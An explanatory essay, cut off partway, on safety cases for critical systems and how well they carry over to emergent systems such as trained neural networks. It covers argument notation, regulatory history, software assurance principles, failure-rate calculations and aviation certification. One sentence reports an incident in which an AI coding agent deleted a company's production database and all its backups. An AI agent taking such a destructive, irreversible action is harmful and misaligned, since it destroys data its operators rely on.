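# Assurance arguments for emergent systems, compared with safety cases for conventional critical systems

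## What are a safety case and an emergent system?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. In Britain, operators of nuclear plants, railways, offshore platforms and military aircraft write safety cases, and regulators or independent assessors examine and challenge them. An emergent system is one whose safety-relevant behaviour arises largely from training or interaction rather than design. The usual examples are neural networks, robot swarms and groups of interacting AI agents. A safety case has to include claims about how the system will behave in conditions it has not yet encountered, and the usual grounds for such claims are weak for emergent systems.

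### The parts of a safety case

A safety case has a claim at the top, a statement that is either true or false, such as "this pump is adequately safe for routine use". Evidence is material that supports the claim and that an outsider can inspect, such as test results, analyses and operating records. The assurance argument is the reasoning that links the evidence to the claim. It also relies on assumptions, which the author accepts without proof, and on a context, which defines the terms and where the claim applies.

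Stroud (2026), in *Assurance Cases Past, Present and Future*, quotes two definitions that the international standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026 borrows from logic. An argument is valid if the truth of all its premises would guarantee the conclusion, and sound if it is valid and its premises are in fact true. Most real safety arguments are not strictly valid. Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, describes them as mostly inductive, meaning the evidence makes the claim probable without proving it, and traces their form to the philosopher Stephen Toulmin. Toulmin's most useful term here is the warrant, which is the reason the data support the claim. For example, if bench tests show that a pump delivers the right dose, the warrant is the engineer's justification for thinking it will do the same when strapped to a patient.

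Hawkins works through a small example, an infusion pump that gives insulin to patients, in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). Researchers at the University of York developed this notation in the 1990s. It is a way of drawing arguments: claims ("goals") go in rectangles, strategies in parallelograms, context in rounded boxes and evidence ("solutions") in circles. In words, the top of the diagram looks like this:

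- Goal: the infusion pump is adequately safe for routine use.
  - Context: "infusion pump" means the pump in a named design document. "Routine use" means the use that the user's guide describes. "Adequately safe" means that every hazard is as low as reasonably practicable.
  - Strategy: take each credible hazard in the hazard log in turn.
    - Goal: the risk of hypoglycaemia (blood sugar below the safe minimum) is as low as reasonably practicable.
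    - Goal: the same for hyperglycaemia (blood sugar above the safe maximum).
    - Goal: the same for infection from using the pump.

The author then breaks down each lower goal in the same way, until each goal is small enough for evidence to support it directly. For hypoglycaemia, that evidence might include the dose tests.

"As low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP) is a British legal standard that requires an operator to reduce a risk unless the cost of doing so is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. In *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?*, Sujan, Habli and colleagues (2016) trace it to a 1949 court case over the death of a National Coal Board employee.

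The pump's safety case would look slightly different in Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE), a notation associated with the consultancy Adelard. CAE users build each step of an argument from one of five standard blocks. A "concretion" block turns the vague claim "adequately safe" into the precise "every hazard in the log is ALARP". A "decomposition" block splits that into three claims, one per hazard, and "evidence incorporation" blocks attach the test results at the bottom of the argument. The other two blocks are "substitution", which applies a claim about one object to an equivalent one (for example, from the pump on the test bench to the pumps leaving the factory), and "calculation or proof".

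Writing out the steps shows that the decomposition only works if the log lists all the hazards. If the pump can also give its wearer an electric shock and the log omits this, the three lower claims can all be true while the top claim is false. Assurance 2.0, a stricter recent version of CAE, requires the author to state and defend such side conditions. In GSN, the author can attach the condition to the strategy as an assumption.

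An argument can also depend on unstated assumptions about time. Stroud asks whether a car is roadworthy, and uses two of its annual British test certificates as evidence. In April 2025 the car passed with no remarks, at 51,744 miles. In April 2026, while the first certificate was still in force, it passed again at 57,440 miles, but the inspector noted a nail in a front tyre and a cracked rear lamp unit. The car presumably picked up the nail during the year the first certificate covered. The owner wants to infer from a test on one day that the car will be roadworthy for twelve months. This is still reasonable, because mechanics know how tyres, brakes and lamps wear and roughly how fast.

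### Where the practice came from

The use of safety cases began in British nuclear licensing. After the fire at the Windscale reactor in 1957, Parliament introduced site licences in 1959 and revised the scheme in the Nuclear Installations Act 1965. Sujan and colleagues date the first adoption of safety cases by any British industry to the 1965 Act. According to guidance from ONR, Britain's nuclear regulator, the conditions attached to each licence now require the licensee to produce an adequate safety case for any operation that may affect safety, and to review its safety cases periodically.

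Other industries followed, often after fatal accidents. An explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, and Lord Cullen's public inquiry led to a formal safety case requirement for offshore installations. (Stroud places the origin of the concept here, but this seems to be part of its spread to other industries.) Railway safety case regulations came in 1994, after the King's Cross and Clapham disasters and while privatisation was splitting one operator into many. The Ministry of Defence wrote safety cases into its procurement standard in 1996, and car makers adopted them later through ISO 26262. Since the Grenfell Tower fire, which killed 72 people in 2017, higher-risk residential buildings in Britain have needed something very similar.

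Safety cases reflect a change in how regulators work. Under the older, prescriptive approach, the regulator sets technical rules and the operator follows them. Under a goal-based approach, the regulator sets a goal and the operator must show that it has met it. The goal-based approach suits new technology, for which nobody has yet written the rules, and this helps explain why safety cases appeal to people who work on AI.

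Sujan and colleagues found case studies and anecdotes about safety cases, but no empirical evidence that regulation works better with them than without them. Industries adopted them because making safety reasoning explicit seemed plainly better than leaving it implicit. The airborne side of civil aviation does not require safety cases for certification and has extremely low accident rates. A bad safety case can also do harm. The Royal Air Force Nimrod lost over Afghanistan in 2006 had a safety case that Charles Haddon-Cave's official review called "virtually worthless as a safety tool". None of this counts against stating an argument openly, but a safety case is weak evidence of safety until someone has tried to find a serious flaw in its argument and failed.

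### Why safety belongs to a system in its environment

All three hazards in the pump's log are states of the patient, which is typical. A hazard is a state of the system and its surroundings that can lead to harm, so nobody can list a device's hazards without knowing where it will operate and who will use it. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, argue that safety only makes sense in relation to an environment. They note that the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft, engines and propellers, but never software on its own, which it assesses only as part of a specific function in a specific aircraft. They also distinguish safety, which concerns the harm a system may do to its environment, from security, which concerns the harm the environment may do to the system. AI developers often use "safety" for both.

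Reliability is a separate property: the probability that a component does what its specification demands, for a stated time under stated conditions. A pump that delivers exactly the programmed dose for ten years is very reliable, but it can still kill a patient if a nurse enters ten times the right dose. A railway signal that keeps sticking at red is unreliable, but it usually only delays trains.

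Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, has stressed this distinction for decades, and told the magazine Control that accidents increasingly happen "even though nothing failed". In these accidents, every part works as its designers intended, but the parts interact in a way that nobody had considered. Adding protective parts does not always help. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) gives the example of the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan. In 1966, a piece of zirconium that had been added to the reactor as an extra safety feature broke off and stopped the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted.

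### What "emergent" means

Leveson concludes that safety is an emergent property, in a mild sense of the word. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), an article on what AI developers could learn from past disasters, explains that a property is emergent in this sense if it has a compact description at the level of the whole system and an unwieldy one at the level of the components. The safety of a kettle is emergent in this sense, and engineers can easily predict it.

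From here on, "emergent" has its stronger meaning, which is the one that causes problems for safety cases. Emergent behaviour is behaviour of a whole that nobody could predict from knowledge of its parts and their interactions alone. An airliner's safety is emergent in the mild sense, but the airliner is not an emergent system, because its engineers can work out most of what matters from the parts and how they fit together.

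Emergent behaviour can come from the interaction of many simple parts. JPT, a petroleum engineering journal, gives the example of an ant colony. An ant follows a few simple rules and, on its own, wanders about and dies, but a few thousand ants together build and defend a nest, find food and divide up the work. No scientist could have predicted this by studying ants one at a time. Builders of robot swarms want simple robots to produce complex group behaviour in the same way.

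Training can also produce emergent behaviour, even in a single system. The developers of a neural network choose an objective, data and a procedure that adjusts the network's numerical weights until its outputs score well. Nobody writes down the rule that the finished network follows. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, conventional engineers show that an implementation meets its specification largely by understanding how it works in every circumstance, which is seldom feasible for learned behaviour.

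Unexpected behaviour can also arise when a system interacts with people or with other systems. People adapt to a machine and find uses for it that its designers never imagined. As an example involving other software, Stroud cites an incident from April 2026 in which an AI coding agent at the company PocketOS deleted the production database and all its volume-level backups with a single command to another program. The founder, Jer Crane, blamed failures at two separate vendors. The loss required both an agent that issued the delete command and an interface that let one command reach the backups too, so an assessor who examined only one of them could have missed the danger.

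Systems also differ in how much feedback they contain, and *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) uses a scale devised by the researcher Jochen Fromm. Deterministic components, whose normal behaviour engineers can specify, test and approve in advance, are at the bottom. Higher up, the components shape the behaviour of the whole, which in turn changes how the components behave. Systems with many such loops, including those made up of intelligent agents that adapt, are higher still. Fromm puts "strong" emergence, in which entirely new systems appear on new levels, at the top. Conventional safety engineering is best suited to systems at the bottom of this scale.

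### Ignorance or a limit in principle?

Calling a behaviour unpredictable can mean that prediction is impossible or only that nobody can do it yet. The parts of a trained network are known, and anyone who has the weights can run it on a given input and see the output. But there is not yet a theory that covers the inputs nobody has run, though research may narrow this gap. Some systems may be harder to predict. Running every step of a large swarm might be the only way to learn what it will do, and traders in a market can react to a forecast and so make it wrong. Researchers still disagree about where ordinary complexity ends and emergence in principle begins.

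If a safety case lacks a premise because of ignorance, an engineer can name the missing theory, pay for the research and restrict the system's use in the meantime. If the limit is one of principle, no research will supply the premise, and the safety case must rest on something else, such as a guard. A guard is a simple, separately assured component that checks the complex one at run time and can overrule it. Someone who mistakes ignorance for a limit of principle gives up too early. The opposite mistake seems more dangerous, because it leads people to run a system while they wait for evidence that will never come. According to *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024), classical assurance requires near-complete understanding of how critical components behave, and this is considered infeasible for AI. "Infeasible" is a judgement about practice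 and leaves open whether the obstacle is permanent.

Either way, the difficulty is greatest for two kinds of claim. One is that a system is safe throughout its operating envelope, the set of conditions and states that the safety case covers. The other is that its fallback response is safe, meaning whatever the system does when it leaves the envelope or a guard finds a fault. An envelope always contains more conditions than anyone has tried, and a fallback has to work in the unusual conditions for which records are scarcest. Both claims therefore require a way to predict behaviour in conditions that nobody has yet observed. Even the insulin pump's fallback requires such a prediction. Switching the pump off stops an overdose, but if it stays off, the patient's blood sugar rises towards the other hazard in the log. Doctors know enough physiology to estimate how long the patient has. Anyone writing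 a safety case for an emergent system has to find a comparable basis for prediction or make weaker claims.

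## How do engineers argue that a conventional critical system is safe?

The designers of an airliner or a reactor also have to predict how it will behave in conditions nobody has observed, and they have an established method for doing so. They write down the conditions the system will face, decide what it must never do in them, and check each stage of the design against the previous one. They base some of their premises on physics and inspection, base others on failure records, and assume the rest.

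### Eight steps for an autopilot

Bloomfield and Rushby divide the process into eight simplified steps. For an autopilot that can hold an aeroplane at a chosen altitude, they look roughly like this:

1. Describe the environment. This includes the aeroplane's aerodynamics and structure, the weather, the other systems on board and the pilots. It also includes the sensors, with the ways each can fail and how often.
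2. State the system requirements, meaning the effect the autopilot should have on the aeroplane. In altitude-hold mode, the aeroplane must stay within some range of the chosen altitude. How the autopilot achieves this comes later.
3. Analyse the hazards. Engineers look for combinations of environment and requirements that could lead to harm, such as the nose pitching down without a command. In the nuclear industry they also define a design basis, the worst events that the plant must withstand, such as the largest credible tsunami.
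4. Write the safety requirements. These constrain what the autopilot may do and set tolerable failure rates. For a failure that could destroy the aeroplane, the usual rule is that nobody should expect it in the lifetime of all aircraft of that type, and that no single fault may cause it.
5. Validate the requirements, by checking that they eliminate or reduce every hazard. A remedy can bring hazards of its own, like the zirconium in the Fermi reactor, so engineers who add fire suppression to the electronics bay also have to consider what happens when it fails. They repeat the earlier steps until the list of hazards stops changing.
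6. Write the specification, which describes how the autopilot works. An engineer who notices a new danger while writing it reports back to the system engineers, who may reopen the hazard analysis.
7. Build the autopilot and verify it, by checking that the specification and the finished product satisfy the safety requirements. Aircraft makers mostly use code reviews, automated analysis of the code and tests, with very little mathematical proof. A guard can do part of the checking in flight.
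8. Assemble the assurance case, which argues that all this work is enough to justify putting the aeroplane into service.

Rushby (2017), in *Assurance and Assurance Cases*, condenses the technical part of this into four claims:

- The requirements satisfy the customer's intent.
- The assumptions correctly describe the world.
- The specification satisfies the requirements, given the assumptions.
- The implementation satisfies the specification, given the assumptions.

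A system for which all four claims are true has no faults, in Rushby's sense, and cannot fail. Checking the claims about the specification and the implementation means comparing one document with another (counting program code as a document), so engineers can do it line by line and sometimes automate it. The claims about intent and the world are harder to check because engineers must compare a document with something that is not a document. They can search carefully for missing hazards, but they have no test for whether the list is complete.

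### The "4+1" principles for software

Software lengthens the chain from requirement to product because designers turn each safety requirement into many detailed ones before anyone writes code. Avionics, railways and cars each have their own software standard, and IEC 61508 covers programmable safety systems in general. In *The Principles of Software Safety Assurance*, Hawkins, Habli and Kelly found that the standards differ in terminology and detail but share four principles and a fifth that applies across the other four.

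Principle 1 is that developers must define software safety requirements that address what the software could contribute to the system's hazards. Some infusion pumps, for example, had a fault called key bounce. The software read one keystroke as several, so a rate of 10 mL an hour could become 100. The requirement should specify that one press must never count as two, because a general requirement that the software be correct doesn't help a designer prevent this failure. To find such failures, Hawkins, Habli and Kelly (2013), in *Principled Construction of Software Safety Cases*, recommend combining two techniques. In functional failure analysis, engineers take each function and ask what happens if it is missing or wrong. In fault tree analysis, they start from the hazard and work backwards to the combinations of events that could cause it.

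Principle 2 is that designers must preserve the intent of a safety requirement as they break it into details. In 1993 a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in heavy rain. The high-level requirement that the thrust reversers and the spoilers (wing panels that help slow an aircraft) must not deploy in the air was sound. The designers had translated "on the ground" into sensor readings. The spoilers would deploy only with more than 12 tons of weight on each main landing gear or with wheels turning faster than 72 knots, and the reversers would deploy only with the weight. The pilots had banked the aircraft to allow for a crosswind but met a tailwind instead, so only one side touched down at first, and the wheel on that side slid on the water without spinning up. Because neither condition was met and the pilots had no override, the spoilers and reversers did not deploy in time. The aircraft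 ran into an embankment, and two of the 70 people on board died.

The Warsaw software did exactly what its detailed requirements specified. Developers usually rely on traceability, a record that links each requirement to the more detailed ones below it, but a complete set of links would not have revealed the problem. Hawkins and colleagues therefore want developers to argue, at each level of design, that the detailed requirements produce the same behaviour as the original ones.

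The standards cover Principle 3, that the software must satisfy its safety requirements, better than the other principles. Developers test individual units against the detailed design and the assembled software against the architecture, and they add reviews, analysis and sometimes proof. None of these methods is complete. Tests cover only some of the possible inputs, and a proof about the logic does not show that the hardware matches the model. NASA lost its Mars Polar Lander in 1999, probably because a software error shut down the descent engines too early. Investigators judged that the tests had not adequately covered brief false signals from the touchdown sensors.

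Principle 4 requires developers to find and deal with hazardous behaviour that the design itself introduces. In 2001 an accelerometer failed on a Boeing 777, and the software correctly ignored it and used a backup. Four years later the backup failed too, on a flight out of Perth. The software went back to the first accelerometer because, after a restart, it no longer had a record of the fault. The pilot had to disengage the autopilot and fly back by hand. To prevent such failures, developers usually do a fresh hazard analysis of each level of the design and check for ordinary programming mistakes. Hawkins and colleagues found that the standards discuss this analysis less than anything else in the principles, because they treat safety analysis as a job for the system engineers. This gap is significant because Principle 4 is the part of conventional software practice that comes closest to dealing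 with emergent behaviour.

The "+1" principle is that confidence in all this should match the software's contribution to the risk. If the primary flight computer of a Boeing 777 fails, the crew may lose control with no further protection, so Boeing used triple redundancy and extensive evidence, including mathematical proofs. At Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, a hard-wired protection system backs up the computerised one. The two systems fail independently enough that the engineers could split the risk between them and accept less evidence for the software. Engineers usually justify their confidence in a separate confidence argument, which gives the reasons for trusting the main argument and the sources of doubt about it.

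### Assumptions, facts and statistics

*The future of goal-based assurance cases* (Bishop, Bloomfield and Guerra) divides the evidence in a safety case into facts, assumptions and sub-claims. Sub-claims need support of their own, so the argument ultimately rests only on facts and assumptions. Statistics are worth separating from the other facts because they support a different type of claim.

| Ingredient | Examples | Claims it can support | Typical weakness |
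|---|---|---|---|
| Assumptions | Storms stay within the design basis; pilots respond to an alarm; two valves fail independently | The conditions under which the other claims hold | The world turns out differently |
| Facts | Physics, proofs, inspections, traceability records | Yes-or-no claims, such as "no single fault can release the brakes" | The fact is about a model or a document, and the real system differs |
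| Statistics | Component failure rates, test results, service records | Claims about frequency, such as "fails at most once in 10,000 hours" | Too few data, or data from different conditions |

Other things being equal, Bishop and colleagues prefer deterministic arguments, which apply fixed rules to reach a true or false answer, to probabilistic ones. They rank both above qualitative arguments, such as an appeal to staff experience. Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate the advantage of deterministic arguments with the fear that a civil reactor might explode like a nuclear bomb. Showing that the core contains too little fissile material ever to form a critical configuration is much more convincing than estimating the probability that it would form one while melting.

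Most safety cases need all of these ingredients together. Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, explains how they combine when the top claim is a probability. Given assumptions such as "at most three accelerometers have failed", the argument itself concludes that there will be no catastrophic failure, with no probability attached. Engineers then use component records to estimate how often that assumption will be false, and carry this figure up to the top claim. They still need the logic to show that the aeroplane is safe when the assumption holds, because the statistics only measure how likely it is to hold.

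Assumptions about people are harder to put a number on. According to the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance for makers of transport aircraft, it is not currently feasible to quantify the probability of crew errors. The manufacturer has to check, with the help of pilots and human factors specialists, that the crew will recognise a warning and can reasonably be expected to act on it in time. If so, and if the workload is not excessive, the analysis may assume that the crew responds correctly, in effect with a probability of 100%.

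### Safety integrity levels

IEC 61508 defines four safety integrity levels (SILs) that specify how reliable a protective function must be. Each level sets a band of acceptable failure rates or probabilities, depending on how often the function is used. For functions needed at most about once a year, the band gives the probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that the function fails when needed. For functions in frequent or continuous use, it gives the number of dangerous failures per hour.

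| Level | Failure on demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million |

For hardware that fails at random, engineers can calculate the failure rate from component data and compare it with the band for the required safety integrity level (SIL). For software, the level mainly determines which development methods the standard recommends. "SIL 3 software" therefore usually means that the developers followed the practices for SIL 3, not that anyone has measured a failure rate. Weaver, McDermid and Kelly write in *Software Safety Arguments* that developers normally show software is fit for use mainly by appeal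 to the standard, with evidence such as test results in support.

### Two relief valves

A small calculation shows how the ingredients work together, and how much can depend on one assumption. Suppose that the pressure in a vessel rises dangerously 0.1 times a year, or once a decade, and that the vessel bursts unless a relief valve opens. The tolerable accident rate is 1 in 100,000 a year. The accident rate is the demand rate multiplied by the probability of failure on demand, so the protection may fail on at most

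0.00001 ÷ 0.1 = 0.0001, or 1 demand in 10,000.

Each available valve fails 1 time in 100. The designer fits two, either of which can relieve the pressure alone. If they fail independently, both fail with probability 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, which exactly meets the target.

But the valves may come from the same batch, sit in the same corrosive fluid and get their settings from the same technician. Suppose that 5% of each valve's failures have a cause that disables both at once. Then the probability that the pair fails is

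(0.05 × 0.01) + (0.95 × 0.01)² = 0.0005 + 0.00009 = 0.00059.

This is about 5.9 demands in 10,000, which makes the accident rate about six times the tolerable one. Common causes account for roughly 85% of that rate. The individual valves are unchanged, and their test records would look the same as before. Whether the design passes depends only on the independence assumption. Because the design has no margin, any share of common-cause failures above zero would make it miss the target.

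A third identical valve would hardly help, because if the common causes disable all three, the protection still fails about 5 times in 10,000. Better valves would work if each failed only about once in 520 demands. It may be cheaper to add a different type of protection, such as a switch that shuts off the source of pressure. Even a poor switch that fails 1 time in 10 would reduce the total to 0.59 in 10,000 if it shared no causes of failure with the valves, which is another independence assumption. The hard-wired backup at Sizewell B follows the same reasoning.

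Engineers are unlikely to measure the 5% on the actual vessel, where a demand occurs once a decade, so they usually estimate it from judgement and experience with similar equipment. Aircraft designers face the same problem, and the FAA does not let them rely on multiplying probabilities alone. They must assume that any single element can fail during a flight, however improbable that is, and show that the result is not catastrophic. This rule gives some protection if a number in the calculation is wrong. Designers must also consider common causes of failure.

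### Why aviation gives software no failure rate

The independence problem is worst for software. Two copies of one program that receive the same inputs will generally fail together, so close to 100% of their failures are shared. Software also does not wear out. A fault is present from the day a programmer or designer introduces it, but it causes a failure only when the program receives inputs that trigger it. A software failure rate therefore mostly measures how often those inputs occur.

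Aircraft systems as a whole do have numerical targets. The FAA groups failure conditions by severity and sets a maximum average probability for each group, to within an order of magnitude. The limits are one per 100,000 flight hours for "major" conditions, one per 10 million for "hazardous" ones and one per billion for "catastrophic" ones, which involve multiple deaths and usually the loss of the aeroplane.

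*New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (Rushby, 2011) gives one explanation for the limit of 1 in a billion per hour on the probability of a catastrophic failure condition. A fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, accumulates about 10 million hours. If each aircraft has 10 systems with 10 potentially catastrophic failure conditions apiece, it has 100 such conditions. For none of them to be expected in the life of the fleet, the probability of each can be at most about 1 in a billion per hour. Modern fleets are far larger and fly more, so the figure is now mostly a convention.

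Engineers assign software a level instead of a share of this budget. The avionics standard DO-178C has five levels, from A, for software whose failure could be catastrophic, down to E. Level A developers must meet 71 objectives, 33 of them with checks by people independent of the development team. Level B has 69 objectives, 21 of them with independent checks. The objectives cover, for example, the accuracy of requirements, the coverage of tests and the links between requirements and code. DO-178C states that the available methods of predicting software reliability do not give results that deserve confidence. The FAA similarly reasons that exhaustive tests can find the design errors in a simple system, but a complex one has too many states to test exhaustively, so its makers have to control errors through the way they develop it.

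This leaves a puzzle, which Rushby raised in 2011. The tolerable failure rate falls by a factor of 100 from one severity class to the next, but the higher software levels only demand more evidence of correctness. Why should more evidence of correctness mean fewer failures? Rushby's answer starts from a simple identity:

probability of failure on demand = probability that the system is faulty × probability that it fails if it is faulty.

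Early nuclear regulators seem to have assumed that the system was faulty, and used extensive random tests to show that the probability of it failing was still below 1 in 1,000. Aviation engineers seem to assume instead that a faulty system will fail, and put all their effort into making faults unlikely. But to reach a failure probability of 1 in a billion this way, assessors would need to be 99.9999999% sure that the software has no faults, which Rushby calls "completely implausible".

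Rushby's later solution is to go back to the words behind the number, that a catastrophic failure should not be expected in the whole life of the fleet. Let *p* be the probability that the system has no faults, and *f* the probability that a faulty system fails on any one flight. The probability of surviving *n* flights is then

*p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)ⁿ.

The second term shrinks towards zero as the number of flights grows, but the first does not change. If the assessors are 90% confident that there are no faults, the fleet has at least a 90% chance of never suffering a failure, however long it flies. Careful reviews and tests could plausibly justify 90% confidence. This is not enough alone, because one in ten such aircraft types would be expected to have a fault, and for that one the reassurance has to come from failure-free flying.

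Rushby offers this as an after-the-fact explanation of why certification has worked. Regulators do not calculate *p*, and nobody knows how to measure it. Still, his explanation is the best account available of what evidence of correctness contributes. A claim that a design has no relevant faults covers every future flight, which no realistic number of test flights can do.

### Where the argument has failed

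According to Bloomfield and Rushby, no modern aircraft accident has resulted from a failure of verification, even though verification methods are fairly elementary. They trace all such failures to problems in validating requirements, which may involve the description of the environment, the hazard analysis or the organisation. Rushby likewise found in 2011 that essentially all known failures of flight software came from improper requirements and none from programming errors.

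The pattern fits the four claims, since verification compares documents and validation does not, but there are reasons for some caution. Aircraft companies do not publish their internal data, so outsiders learn only about faults that caused an incident. The boundary between the categories is also unclear. One engineer might call the Perth accelerometer problem a design error, and another might say that a requirement to remember failed parts was missing. And the good record of verification may be due in large part to the industry's practice of changing designs slowly, investigating every accident and employing firms with long experience. Rushby suspects that the software standard alone is a weaker guarantee than the record suggests.

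The Boeing 737 MAX shows that a missed hazard can be fatal. Boeing added a function called MCAS, which moved the horizontal stabiliser to push the nose down when the angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) became too high. On any one flight, MCAS relied on a single angle-of-attack sensor. False readings set it off repeatedly on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019. The crews lost control and both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in total, even though MCAS had worked as specified. Bloomfield and Rushby call the crashes a typical but egregious example of a hazard not being dealt with, in this case one faulty sensor.

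The mistake had such large consequences because the safety requirements for a design depend on how severe engineers think a hazard is. Boeing had rated an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", assuming pilots would quickly recognise and counter it. The FAA tolerates a major condition about once in 100,000 flight hours and allows a single failure to cause it. No single failure may cause a "catastrophic" condition, so that rating would have ruled out a design that relied on one sensor. After the wrong rating, even perfect verification would only have confirmed that MCAS did what its designers wanted.

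The rating in turn depended on an assumption about how crews would respond. The crews faced repeated nose-down commands and several other warnings at the same time, and they did not respond as the analysis had assumed. In 2020, Congress passed a certification reform act requiring manufacturers to clearly document certain failure modes and the pilot response times to them, and the FAA's 2024 guidance implements that requirement. Reviewers can now find and challenge the assumption more easily, but it remains an assumption because the FAA still considers crew errors impossible to quantify.

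## How much can tests and operating records prove?

An engineer who cannot argue from the design can still run the system and count its failures. This works well for modest claims. For example, 3,000 realistic demands without a failure are good evidence that a protective function fails less than once in 1,000 demands. Using the same method to show that a system meets the much lower failure rates that aviation requires would take hundreds of thousands of years.

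### The failure-free bound

Suppose a system fails at random at a constant average rate of *r* per hour. The probability that it runs for *t* hours without failing is then e^(−*rt*). An engineer who wants to rule out a rate as bad as *r* chooses a test so long that a system with that rate would have only a 5% chance of getting through it:

e^(−*rt*) = 0.05, so *t* = ln(20) ÷ *r* ≈ 3 ÷ *r*.

A system with a higher failure rate would be even less likely to pass the test. So after about 3/*r* hours without a failure, the engineer can claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below *r*. For 99% confidence, the test has to last 4.6/*r* hours. One failure during the test raises the 95% requirement to about 4.7/*r* hours, and two raise it to 6.3/*r*.

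The table applies the bound to the FAA's three limits and to automated cars whose makers want to claim fewer than one collision per 3.85 million km. Each car drives 320 km a day.

| Claim, with 95% confidence | Failure-free operation | Time with one copy | Time with 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 failure in 100,000 hours | 300,000 hours | 34 years | 12 days |
| Under 1 failure in 10 million hours | 30 million hours | 3,400 years | 3.4 years |
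| Under 1 failure in 1 billion hours | 3 billion hours | 340,000 years | 340 years |
| Under 1 collision in 3.85 million km | 11.6 million km | 99 years | 36 days |

A company with a fleet could easily meet the car's target, but even 1,000 aircraft flying day and night could not realistically meet the billion-hour target.

Someone also has to set the target that the evidence must meet. ISO 21448, the car industry's standard for hazards that arise without any component failing, asks developers to argue that few unknown dangerous conditions remain. But the standard gives no guidance on how to set the numerical criterion for "few", as Burton and McDermid (2023) point out in *Closing the gaps*.

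"95% confidence" means that a system with a failure rate of *r* would have failed during such a test 95 times in 100. It does not mean that this particular system has a 95% probability of having a failure rate below *r*. To get that kind of probability, the engineer must take the Bayesian approach, starting with some belief about the failure rate and updating it with the test results.

### Two papers on ultra-high dependability

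In 1993, two pairs of researchers separately concluded that no statistical method could avoid these numbers for software.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) first considered plain testing of a flight system that is allowed to fail with a probability of 1 in a billion on a ten-hour mission. That probability implies an average of about 10 billion hours between failures. The first failure would take about 1.14 million years to appear with one copy on test, and about 114,000 years with ten. They thought budgets would rarely allow more than ten copies.

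Butler and Finelli then looked at reliability growth models. Programmers run a program until it fails, fix the bug and run it again, and the model predicts future reliability from the improvement so far. In one experiment, a program failed on 98% of inputs after programmers removed one bug and on 0.08% after they removed six. Butler and Finelli extended the trend and found that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target. Finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years. Across the six programs in the experiment, the time to find the last bug ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. These estimates all assume that the trend continues far beyond the data.

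Writing several versions of the program and combining their outputs by vote does not help with the proof. Someone would have to show that the versions almost never fail together, and testing for rare joint failures takes as long as testing for any other rare failure.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, took the Bayesian route. They considered an observer who starts with no useful belief about the failure rate and watches a program run for *t* hours without failing. The probability that it will run for a further *s* hours is

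*t* ÷ (*t* + *s*).

After a program has run for 1,000 hours without failure, it has an even chance of running for another 1,000 without failure, but we can be 95% sure only that it will run for about another 53. To have an even chance of running for a billion hours without failure, it must first be observed running for a billion hours without failure, unless evidence from outside the test already justified strong confidence in its reliability.

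They spend most of their paper looking for that something. A good development process is an obvious candidate. If a method has produced *n* successful systems out of *n*, and the observer began with no opinion of it, the probability that the next one will succeed is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successes out of ten, that probability is 11/12, so the next system has a 1 in 12 chance of missing its target. Even this figure assumes that the new project is similar to the old ones, and nobody has a good measure of similarity between software projects.

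Bug fixing also brings diminishing returns. In one command and control system, nearly twelve times as much test time increased the average time between failures less than fourfold. The bugs that cause frequent failures tend to show up early. The rest are hard to find, and removing any one of them brings little benefit. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. Each fix can also introduce a new and possibly worse fault, which the engineer can rule out only by running the program for a long time again.

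In other branches of engineering, a severe test can replace a long one. For example, a bridge that holds twice its rated load will almost certainly hold the rated load. This mostly doesn't work for software, which has no equivalent of load. A program may handle a huge input and then fail on a particular combination of small ones.

Littlewood and Strigini allowed that very reliable software may exist. They mentioned American telephone exchanges that reportedly met a limit of three minutes of downtime a year, with evidence from many copies in service. But they argued that a maker who achieved ultra-high dependability would not know it until the product had seen a great deal of use. They therefore suggested designing the system around the software so that nobody has to rely on such a claim. British nuclear guidelines of the time did this by never crediting safety-critical software with a failure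 probability lower than 1 in 10,000 demands.

Computing power is now much cheaper, which has weakened one premise of these arguments. Butler and Finelli had worked out that test time depends on how much faster than real life the tests run. A system that receives one input a day would need only 1.3 years of testing if each test took a tenth of a second. They saw no such saving for a flight computer, which receives ten inputs a second. Today a developer could run a million simulations of a flight computer in parallel and accumulate 3 billion hours in about four months. But the simulated world would have to match the real one closely enough to support a claim about one event in a billion hours, and nobody could check the match without data on events that rare.

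### How much a doubt costs

Most assessors cannot fully describe their beliefs about a failure rate. They are more likely to make a single statement, such as "I am 95% confident that it fails less than once in 1,000 demands". But the rest of the safety case needs one number for the probability of failure, and using 1 in 1,000 would ignore the 5% chance that the system fails more often.

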